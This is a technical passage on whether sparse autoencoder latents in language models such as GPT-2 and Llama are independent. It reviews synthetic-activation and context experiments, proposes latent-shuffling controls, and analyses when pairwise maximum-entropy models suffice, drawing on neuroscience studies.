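Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, made artificial activation vectors out of SAE latents and tested whether GPT-2 Small responded to them as it does to real ones. They worked with the residual stream just before the model's second block, at the last token of ten-token prompts. An SAE reconstructed each real activation from about 21 active latents on average. To make an artificial activation, they kept the values of these latents but assigned them to other latents, which they chose in three ways:

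- **Random.** Choose the new latents at random.
- **Frequency.** Replace each latent with one of the ten whose activation frequency is most similar.
- **Frequency and overlap.** Choose a new top latent (the one with the largest value) that has a similar frequency to the old one and a cosine similarity with it close to 0.42, the average between two real activations. Then choose the others so that each has the same cosine similarity with the new top latent as the original had with the old one.

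For comparison, they also drew random vectors from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

The sensitivity test moved a real activation towards a target in 100 steps and measured, at each step, how far the activation after the last layer had moved. This distance typically rises slowly at first and then jumps, and the test located the jump at the step where the distance rose fastest. Over 1,000 trials per type of target, the jump came earlier when the target was another real activation than when it was a Gaussian vector.

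The table compares the distribution of jump steps for each type of target with the distribution for real targets. The mismatch is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 trials each, a mismatch above about 0.06 is unlikely to be due to chance. Fixed steps all have the same length, while relative steps each cover 1% of the distance to the target.

| Target | Mean jump step (fixed steps) | Mismatch (fixed steps) | Mismatch (relative steps) |
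|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 41.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Frequency and overlap | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian vector | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Each added statistic improves the match when the steps are fixed. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relationships between latents matter, and that real activations are not a "bag of SAE latents".

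The case for particular statistics is less clear with relative steps. With fixed steps, a nearby target produces an early jump just because it is nearby, and the rule for choosing the top latent puts the target closer to the starting point. When Giglemiani and colleagues dropped that rule but kept the other overlaps, the mismatch with fixed steps rose back to 0.31, the same as for frequency alone. With relative steps, the same change gave the best match of any artificial activation, with a mismatch of 0.17. They write that matching frequency also helps with relative steps, but in their own figures random latents had a lower mismatch than latents matched for frequency.

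Still, no method of choosing latents produced artificial activations that matched real ones as closely as SAE reconstructions did. The reconstructions use the same SAE, so its errors can't account for most of the difference. The artificial activations are missing something about which latents occur together and with what values.

A second experiment supports this. Real activations sit on plateaus, regions where a small change in any direction has little effect on the final layer. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each type of activation, moved towards a random vector, and recorded when the distance at the last layer passed a threshold. Real activations had the flattest plateaus, and activations matched only for frequency had the steepest. Activations also matched for overlap had flatter plateaus, but only about as flat as those of Gaussian vectors. SAE reconstructions also had plateaus.

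Choosing latents independently destroys the tendency of active latents to point in similar directions. In real activations, the average cosine similarity between active latents was about 0.29, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. If 21 latents of equal size all overlapped by 0.29, their sum would be 2.6 times as long as if they were perpendicular. The actual difference is smaller because real latents have very unequal values, with the largest supplying about half of the total. Even the third method did not closely reproduce the real pattern of overlaps, and none of the methods accounted for which latents tend to occur together.

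The Gaussian vectors have the right covariance, so the network's different response to them means that the network is sensitive to something beyond covariance. But the experiment measures only this response, not the neurons' cumulants, and a network could respond strongly to a small departure from the real distribution or not at all to a large one. The results also come from one early layer of one small model.

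### Shuffling the latents

A more direct test would measure how much of the neurons' fourth-order dependence remains when the latents are independent. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so what follows is a design with no results yet.

We can run an SAE on a large sample of text, record the value of every latent at every token, and shuffle each latent's values across tokens independently. Each latent keeps its activation frequency and range of values, but the shuffle removes its relationship with the other latents. Decoding the shuffled values with the original decoder gives artificial neurons.

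The shuffled latents are independent, up to small sampling effects, so the cumulant sum rule predicts the artificial neurons' fourth cumulants from the decoder weights and each latent's own fourth cumulant. Comparing this prediction with the shuffled data is a useful check. In the model with ten topics, the real neurons would have an excess of 1.0, the shuffled neurons 0.1 and Gaussian neurons 0, so mixing independent latents would account for a tenth of the effect.

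Shuffling removes correlations between latents, which also changes the neurons' covariance matrix from $C$ to $\tilde C$. To compare fourth-order statistics fairly, one can multiply the centred artificial activations by $C^{1/2}\tilde C^{-1/2}$. This restores the real covariance, and the result is still a linear mixture of independent latents. The multiplication changes the directions slightly, so it would be sensible to report the comparison with and without it.

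The shuffled data lack the SAE's reconstruction error. The trained SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B explained 85% of the variance on average. Suppose an SAE explains 85% of each neuron's variance and the rest is independent Gaussian noise. Adding this noise to the reconstructions doesn't change their fourth cumulants but raises their variance, so the standardised fourth cumulants of the complete activations are only $0.85^2 = 72\%$ of those of the reconstructions. Leaving the error out would therefore make the shuffled data look 38% too strongly dependent, even if the latents were independent.

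The solution is to put the error back, but from a different token. This gives a series of four datasets, each of which keeps less of the original structure:

| Dataset | Structure it keeps |
|---|---|
| Real activations | Everything |
| Reconstructions plus errors from other tokens | Dependence among latents, but not between latents and errors |
| Shuffled latents, decoded, plus errors from other tokens | Each latent's own distribution and the distribution of errors |
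| Gaussian data | Means and covariances |

Once the covariance is restored in the second and third datasets, the difference between them comes from dependence among the latents. The difference between the first and second datasets measures how strongly the errors are related to the latents, which matters if reconstruction is worse when many features are active. The Gaussian data should have no fourth cumulants, so any we measure in a finite sample are an estimate of the noise.

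Researchers should also measure the fourth cumulants of the reconstruction errors. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand and supplies 1% of a neuron's variance adds about 0.1 to its excess kurtosis, as much as 10,000 equally weighted features of the same frequency add together. An SAE could miss such a feature and still reconstruct activations well. The error could therefore matter for fourth cumulants even though GPT-2's outputs barely change when reconstructions replace the real activations.

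The choice of SAE also matters, because training can add or remove dependence among latents. For example, a Top-K SAE might keep exactly 20 latents active on every token, and shuffling would make that number vary between tokens. If the active latents have equal values, this variation alone adds an excess of about $1/20 = 0.05$, which could make the shuffled neurons *more* dependent than the real ones.

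Some existing methods come close to parts of this design. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces a latent's activations with values drawn at random from its activations on other texts. One version leaves zeros unchanged and replaces positive values only with those from similar positions in the text. Shuffling within groups of positions would likewise prevent unusual first tokens from inflating the difference between real and shuffled data.

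*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses a different shuffle, which assigns each latent's values to another latent, with the same reassignment for every token. Reconstruction gets much worse, but the dependence among the values remains because only their decoder directions change. This shuffle would be a good additional control for the neurons' cumulants. Li and colleagues found that latents that occur together also have similar directions, and the control would show whether this similarity affects the cumulants.

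### Why language makes features dependent

The latents would probably fail an independence test, because words and topics in text are not independent. In the Wikipedia experiments of Prieto and colleagues, the features were the words themselves, so their dependence was known in advance. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

The network reconstructs word $i$ as

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big),$$

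where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if not. The sum is interference from other words. With independent features it is noise, and the network has to remove it with the ReLU and a negative bias. With dependent features it can be useful. If "December" often appears near "Christmas", giving the two words similar directions lets one contribute to the reconstruction of the other.

In the clearest example, the network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" or the surname of a band member when it received the word alone, but in real passages it explained more than half of the variance of each of these words. It reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than in isolation for 81% of the passages containing the word. Interference from related words helped the network reconstruct "Beatles" when it was present, and when it was absent, the ReLU and the bias suppressed the false positive that this interference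 would have caused.

Helpful interference also requires smaller weights. If a network filters out noise, each feature needs a direction of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features, here 10,000. If it instead keeps only the main directions in which words vary together, the sum needs to equal the number of neurons, such as 1,000. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours arrangements based on co-occurrence. In the experiments, words with related meanings clustered clearly in a network with 200 neurons and less clearly in one with 800, but weight decay brought the clusters back.

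Neurons become more dependent when features that co-occur also have similar directions. Two independent features that each have weight $w$ in a neuron together add $2w^4\kappa_4$ to its fourth cumulant. If the two always have the same value, they act as one feature with weight $2w$ and add $16w^4\kappa_4$. If their weights had opposite signs, they would cancel, so the average over random signs would be $8w^4\kappa_4$. Co-occurrence therefore increases the effect fourfold on average, and giving the features similar directions doubles it again. Real features rarely match this perfectly, but the calculation shows why shuffling latents and shuffling their directions would test different things.

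The number of neurons also affects how a network arranges its features. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. Networks with fewer than six neurons arranged the features in the same circle. Those with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs, as Elhage and colleagues' networks did for independent features. Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In an 800-neuron network trained on words, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

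But similar directions don't always result from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative positions of pairs of American cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data, but the network still arranged them as on a map because the task required their coordinates. The network in the word experiments is also much simpler than a language model. It only reconstructs its input, and it records co-occurrence over a passage rather than at a token. The word experiments make dependence among a language model's features likely, but they don't show how strong it is.

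### Active latents change with context

If latents are independent at the level of single tokens, and "shovel" activates one set of them and "yellow" another, then "yellow shovel" should activate both sets. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this prediction in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They built 200 phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, placed each phrase in the sentence "This is a ...", and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

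Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. The share increased with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. The results were broadly similar for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a synthetic test with known features, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to activating the combined set.

Bolik and colleagues looked for the missing latents by applying the same SAE to earlier layers. They found that, in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the missing latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun. At the layer where these latents disappeared, around 80% had inputs close to zero, so most had faded below the activation threshold and few had strongly negative inputs.

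Absorption could explain some of this, if a latent for yellow tools replaced a general one for tools. But Matryoshka SAEs, which aim to reduce absorption, showed similar losses. Bolik and colleagues also think interference from the adjective's latents is too weak to explain the whole effect. The model may also represent a noun differently in different contexts, in which case the noun's features were never independent of the adjective's.

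Counting latents as active or inactive probably exaggerates the change. A latent that falls from just above its threshold to just below it counts as much as one that falls from a high value. If a few latents supply most of an activation, as in GPT-2, a noun could lose half of its active latents while most of its activation vector stays the same. Weighting the latents by their values would measure how much of the representation changes. Adding a word that doesn't describe the noun would be a useful control, because any extra word shifts the noun's position and gives the model more text to attend to.

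## Is pairwise co-occurrence enough to describe the features?

Dependence among SAE latents could still be simple enough that each latent's activation rate and each pair's co-occurrence determine how often every larger combination occurs. Only some logical rules among features produce dependence this simple. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) fits a pairwise model to SAE latents and finds groups of latents that each seem to represent a single curved concept. It doesn't compare this model with one that has higher-order terms, so its results don't show that pairwise co-occurrence is enough.

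### Which rules need only pairs?

In the pairwise model described earlier, the probability of an on/off pattern $\sigma$ is proportional to $e^{-E(\sigma)}$, with the energy

$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_i h_i\sigma_i - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

We impose a strict rule by adding a penalty that is zero for allowed patterns and positive for forbidden ones, multiplied by a large number $B$. As $B$ grows, the forbidden patterns disappear. A pairwise model can express the rule if the penalty contains no product of more than two features. In the table, $q$ is a parent feature, such as "fruit", and $c$ is a child, such as "apple".

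| Rule | Penalty | Features in the largest product |
|---|---|---|
| Two features never occur together | $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ | 2 |
| A child is active only if its parent is | $c(1-q)$ | 2 |
| Exactly $r$ of $k$ features are active | $(\sum_i\sigma_i - r)^2$ | 2 |
| A parent is active exactly when at least one of its two children is | $q+c_1+c_2+c_1c_2-2qc_1-2qc_2$ | 2 |
| A parent is active only if at least one of its two children is | $q(1-c_1)(1-c_2)$ | 3 |
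| An even number of $k$ features is active | $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\prod_i(1-2\sigma_i)$ | $k$ |

The third rule covers both "exactly one of $k$" and a fixed number of active latents. Since $\sigma_i^2=\sigma_i$, its square expands to

$$r^2 + (1-2r)\sum_i\sigma_i + 2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

Even if one penalty contains a product of three features, the rule may not need that product, because a penalty without it might forbid the same patterns. The eight patterns of three features are enough to settle whether the rule needs the product. The next table gives the energy of each pattern in units of $B$.

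| $q, c_1, c_2$ | Child needs parent | Parent needs a child | Both rules | Even number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Sum, even patterns** | **2** | **0** | **3** | **0** |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
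| **Sum, odd patterns** | **2** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

In any pairwise energy, the sum over patterns with an even number of active features equals the sum over patterns with an odd number. This is because each feature is active in two even patterns and two odd ones, and each pair is active together in one of each. Only the product of all three features can make the sums differ, because it is nonzero only in the pattern 1, 1, 1. A strict rule gives forbidden patterns unlimited energy and allowed patterns finite energy. If the forbidden patterns are all even or all odd, the sums can't match, so no pairwise model can express the rule. This rules out "parent needs a child", which forbids only the pattern 1, 0, 0, and parity, the rule in the last column.

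The rule "parent needs a child" becomes pairwise when we add the rule that children need their parent, because together the two rules forbid patterns in both halves of the table. The parent is then the logical OR of its two children. Merchan and Nemenman (2018) also find that OR with two inputs is pairwise in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*.

This doesn't extend to three children that can occur in any combination. When the parent is active, seven of the eight patterns of children are allowed, all but the one with no active child, and the same count rules out a pairwise model. But the error can be small. If the children are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs, the four features have 0.84 bits of total dependence, and the pairwise model fails to capture only 0.009 of them. It wrongly makes the parent active without any child on 0.1% of inputs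 and almost never activates all three children together. If the children exclude one another, the rule is pairwise again, with the penalty $(c_1+c_2+c_3-q)^2$.

In the feature trees of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, siblings never occur together. These trees are also pairwise, if we leave out the extra correlations that the benchmark adds. When a parent is active, each child has some probability of being the active one, and there is some probability that no child is active. Single-feature terms can set all of these probabilities, and pair terms forbid all other combinations.

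An upper limit on the number of active features behaves differently from a fixed number. Pairwise rules can express "at most one" by forbidding any two features from being active together. They can't express "at most two" of three features, which forbids only the pattern with all three active. A Top-K SAE has an upper limit rather than a fixed number if some inputs have fewer than $K$ positive latents.

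Adding hidden variables can reduce any of these rules to pairwise terms. Parity among three features can be enforced with a hidden unit $a$ and the penalty $(\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3-2a)^2$. The penalty is zero when no feature is active and $a=0$, or when two are active and $a=1$. If one or three are active, no value of $a$ makes it zero. For "parent needs a child", a hidden unit can represent "at least one child is active" through the OR penalty, and the rule then involves only the parent and that unit. So a higher-order term among latents may mean that the SAE has no latent for a feature that would make the description pairwise.

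### Curved concepts spread over many latents

Bhalla and colleagues model each feature as contributing a point on a manifold, here a smooth curve or surface of low dimension, rather than some amount of a fixed direction as in the linear mixing model. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's next-token probabilities smoothly, so the curve affects the model's behaviour. To find these curves, they mostly used templated prompts that vary one thing at a time, such as "They are {age} years old", which make a single concept much easier to see than in ordinary text.

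An SAE has to approximate such a curve with straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this, each with its own pattern of couplings $J_{ij}$:

- **Capture.** A small group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and the whole group is active at every point on it. The couplings within the group are positive.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap. The latents exclude one another, so the couplings are negative.
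- **Dilution.** Many latents cover overlapping stretches, with several active at each point. Latents for the same stretch have positive couplings, and latents for distant stretches have negative ones.

They use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. In all three cases, the dependence comes from the shape of one concept. If an SAE has separate latents for Monday and Tuesday, their mutual exclusion reflects how the SAE divided up the week rather than a relation between two features that the model represents separately.

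Pairwise terms are enough to describe simple versions of all three patterns. "All active or all inactive" means that every pair of latents is equal, and "at most one active" means that no two are active together. In a simple case of dilution, latents are arranged around a circle, each point on the circle activates two neighbours, and no latent is active when the concept is absent. A pairwise model can represent this by giving each active latent an energy of $B > 0$, each pair of active neighbours $-2B$, and every other active pair a large positive energy. The states with no active latents or just two active neighbours then have zero energy, and all other states have higher energy. So we expect a pairwise model to find such groups, whether or not it describes the relations between different concepts.

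Their synthetic benchmark tests whether it does. It contains 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, six variants each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input is the sum of points from four manifolds chosen at random, with all manifolds scaled to the same typical size. Bhalla and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active per input. They then recovered the groups in four steps:

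1. Record whether each latent is active on each input.
2. Fit the pairwise model by pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each latent from all the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings.
3. Divide the latents into communities with strong couplings of either sign.
4. Check that the values of the latents in each community vary along only a few dimensions.

The couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, and decoding each block separately reproduced the manifold's shape. The blocks were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents. Capture would require roughly that many, since four shapes are present at once and most lie in two to four dimensions. Manifolds had to share latents when fewer were active, and the blocks broke up when more were.

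However, the SAEs that scored best on a direct measure of capture had about four active latents. That measure picks a few decoder directions for each manifold and tests how well the latents with those directions reconstruct it. Four active latents average one per manifold, so even the best score can hardly represent full capture. Latents also can't be negative, so two of them can reach only part of a circle centred on the origin. Bhalla and colleagues prove that accurate reconstruction leads to capture under certain conditions, but they assume an idealised decoder whose coefficients can have either sign.

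The signs of the couplings in a Top-K SAE are also hard to interpret. When exactly $K$ latents are active on every input, adding the same number to every coupling changes the energy of every possible pattern equally. The data therefore can't determine whether the couplings are positive or negative overall, so this depends on the penalty used in fitting. The theorem that a zero coupling means conditional independence doesn't apply either, because it requires every pattern to have a positive probability. Differences between couplings are more reliable, and they are enough to reveal blocks.

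### The same method on a language model

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the layer 19 residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. None captured the manifolds compactly. Each manifold's reconstruction kept improving with more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. On the manifold of years, some latents were active every ten years, apparently encoding the last digit, while others covered a decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds.

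They then compared five ways of measuring how closely two latents are related, using the three best latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of one latent given another separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder similarity and the correlation between latents' values separated them less clearly. This is a small test, with only nine latents, and it gives no reason to prefer the couplings to the much simpler conditional probability.

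Finally, Bhalla and colleagues ran the whole procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. It recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew about, and found a new one representing the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The ambiguity in the couplings is much smaller here because the number of active latents isn't fixed. They call the procedure a workaround because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

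Exclusion between rare latents is also hard to detect. Suppose 1% of tokens involve a day of the week and seven latents divide these tokens equally. Each latent is then active on 0.14% of tokens, so two independent latents this rare would occur together about twice in a million tokens. Finding no co-occurrences in a million tokens would be weak evidence of exclusion, because independent latents would give the same result about one time in seven.

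### Why small groups look pairwise

A good pairwise fit to a few latents would say little about the whole dictionary. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, showed this for recordings of brain cells. Take $N$ units that are each active with probability about $p$, and suppose that $Np$ is much less than one. Let $D_{\text{ind}}$ be the error of a model that treats the units as independent, which equals their total dependence, and let $D_{\text{pair}}$ be the error of the pairwise model. To leading order, Roudi and colleagues find

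$$D_{\text{ind}} \approx g_{\text{ind}}\,N(N-1)\,p^2, \qquad D_{\text{pair}} \approx g_{\text{pair}}\,N(N-1)(N-2)\,p^3 ,$$

so the share of the dependence that the pairwise model misses is

$$\frac{D_{\text{pair}}}{D_{\text{ind}}} \approx \frac{g_{\text{pair}}}{g_{\text{ind}}}\,(N-2)\,p .$$

Most inputs activate none of the units in a small group, some activate one, a few activate two, and hardly any activate three. The independent model goes wrong when two units are active together, but the pairwise model goes wrong only when three are, which is so rare that its error is small whether or not the true distribution is pairwise. The factors $g$ depend on correlations between two and three units, while behaviour in large groups depends on correlations of every order. A good fit to a small group therefore can't predict the fit to a large one.

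The crossover is at about $N = 1/p$, where one unit in the group is active on average. In the BatchTopK SAE above, the average latent is active on one token in 512. If $g_{\text{pair}}$ and $g_{\text{ind}}$ are equal, a pairwise model of ten typical latents misses only about 1.6% of their dependence, whatever rules the latents follow. A good fit is informative only for groups considerably larger than 512 latents, and the whole dictionary is 64 times larger than the crossover. Roudi and colleagues estimate that most of the groups of brain cells studied by 2009 were below the crossover, including the groups of ten in the retina.

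They also point out that researchers can make any pairwise model look better by recording activity in shorter time windows, since this lowers $p$. Similarly, in text, a latent is active in a much smaller fraction of single tokens than of 256-token blocks, so pairwise models will tend to fit better when activity is measured per token.

The argument has an exception that may matter for SAEs. It assumes that $g_{\text{pair}}$ and $g_{\text{ind}}$ are moderate, which requires that units don't occur together vastly more often than chance. Suppose three latents are only ever active two at a time, with each of the three pairs occurring on 0.1% of inputs. Each latent is then active on 0.2% of inputs, so $(N-2)p$ is only 0.002, but each pair occurs 250 times more often than chance. The pairwise model misses 42% of the dependence. It makes each pattern with exactly two active latents about 11 times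 too rare and often activates all three together, which never happens in the data. Latents tied to the same rare topic could plausibly occur together this often, so low activity doesn't guarantee that a pairwise model will fit.

Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) tested larger groups of neurons in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, using recordings from the cortex of rats foraging in an arena. Pairwise models described small groups very well, but the share of the dependence they captured fell to around 20% at about 40 cells and stayed near that level up to 100. Low activity alone didn't guarantee a good fit, since the models captured only about 60% of the dependence among 20 cells with very low firing rates.

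For one group of 15 cells, Olsen and colleagues also fitted a model with three-way terms. The table gives each model's error in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| Model | 10-millisecond windows | 80-millisecond windows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0175 | 0.3082 |
| Pairwise | 0.0068 | 0.1551 |
| With three-way terms | 0.0063 | 0.1165 |

The pairwise model captures a similar share of the dependence with short windows (61%) and long ones (50%). Adding three-way terms reduces the remaining error by a quarter with long windows, but makes little difference with short ones because hardly any dependence is left to explain.

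### Other explanations for good pairwise fits

Low activity can't explain every success of pairwise models. Barreiro and colleagues note that some of the successful fits to brain recordings came from groups outside the low-activity regime, which they explain by the single-peaked common input described earlier. They add that low activity doesn't necessarily explain why models that connect only neighbouring cells also work. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* raises the related objection that treating weak but widespread correlations as a small correction to independence can fail for a large group, even though it works for each pair.

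Strong dependence can also make a pairwise model sufficient. Merchan and Nemenman show this with a chain of exclusive-ors. Unit 3 is the exclusive-or of units 1 and 2, which no pairwise model can express. Unit 4 is the exclusive-or of units 2 and 3, so it always equals unit 1. Unit 5 is the exclusive-or of units 2 and 4, so it always equals unit 3. A pairwise model can express equality, so only the first of the three constraints needs a three-way term.

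They found the same effect in simulated networks of up to 22 units whose true interactions involved only three or four units at a time. The pairwise model's error was largest, at around 0.3 bits per unit, in networks with intermediate entropy, and fell close to zero when strong interactions left only a few likely patterns. In the networks the model fit well, the units formed tight clusters, so the model only needed to tie each unit to a representative of its cluster.

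This explanation probably applies to few SAE latents, because it requires strong correlations within clusters and most pairs of latents are close to independent. A group of latents that captures a manifold would be an exception, since its members are always active together. Merchan and Nemenman raise a similar doubt about whether the explanation applies to the retina, where cells rarely fire and correlations rarely exceed 0.2.

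They also mention that recording only a few of many units may weaken the higher-order interactions among those few. This can't always be true, because leaving out a shared cause can create such interactions, as in the earlier example with one hidden feature. Which effect is stronger for SAE latents would depend on what the SAE leaves out.

### What on/off states leave out

The pairwise models above use only whether each latent is active. How much information this loses depends on how the SAE represents the concept. Suppose two latents capture a circle, with values $1.5+\cos\varphi$ and $1.5+\sin\varphi$ whenever the concept is present. Both are then active at every angle $\varphi$, so the on/off states show only that the concept is present, and only the values give its position on the circle. If separate latents tile the circle instead, the on/off states give the position to within one tile.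 A test based on on/off states could therefore find simple pairwise structure in an SAE that captures a concept well, while missing most of what its latents represent.

One solution is to use more than two states. Neuron activity in the nematode *C. elegans* varies continuously, so Chen, Randi and colleagues (*Searching for collective behavior in a small brain*, 2018) classified each neuron as rising, falling or flat. Their pairwise model matched how often each neuron was in each state and how often each pair was in the same state. They fitted it to five sixths of the data, tested it on the rest, and found no overfitting for groups of up to 50 neurons. A model that matched the full table of joint states for every pair did overfit. For SAE latents, the states could be inactive, weak and strong, but the extra parameters would require more text.

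### A test of sufficiency

Held-out data can also show whether pairs are enough. In a pairwise model, the log-odds that a latent is active depend linearly on the states of the others:

$$\ln\frac{P(\sigma_i=1 \mid \text{others})}{P(\sigma_i=0 \mid \text{others})} = h_i + \sum_{j\ne i} J_{ij}\,\sigma_j .$$

A three-way interaction adds products $\sigma_j\sigma_k$ to the right side. We can therefore fit one logistic regression with only the linear terms and another that also includes products, then compare how well they predict latent $i$ in held-out documents. If pairs are sufficient, the products should not improve the predictions. For the three latents that are active two at a time, the products would improve them a lot, because latent 1 is active when exactly one of the others is and inactive otherwise, which no linear rule can express.

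This comparison avoids adding up the probabilities of all possible patterns, which is impractical for more than a few dozen latents. Splitting the text by document prevents neighbouring tokens from being split between the training and test sets. The groups should range from a few latents to well beyond the crossover and include related latents as well as random ones. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 5.9 trillion possible triplets, so in practice the products would have to come from candidate groups, such as the communities Bhalla and colleagues found.

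Top-K SAEs are a poor choice for this test because, if exactly $K$ latents are active, the states of the others determine the state of any one latent, and linear terms alone predict it perfectly. BatchTopK mostly avoids this problem. Running the same comparison on artificial data drawn from the fitted pairwise model would also be useful, since any apparent gain from the products there must be an error of the method.

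Held-out prediction is a stricter test than checking a few summary statistics. Olsen and colleagues found that pairwise models could predict three-way correlations and the number of active cells fairly well even in groups where they captured little of the total dependence. Still, checking the number of active latents can expose a serious failure. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that pairwise models with activity rates and correlations typical of the cortex predict a second state, absent from the data, in which up to 90% of the cells are active at once. The usual fitting methods can miss this state in groups of only about 50 cells, so a model can appear to have converged when it hasn't.
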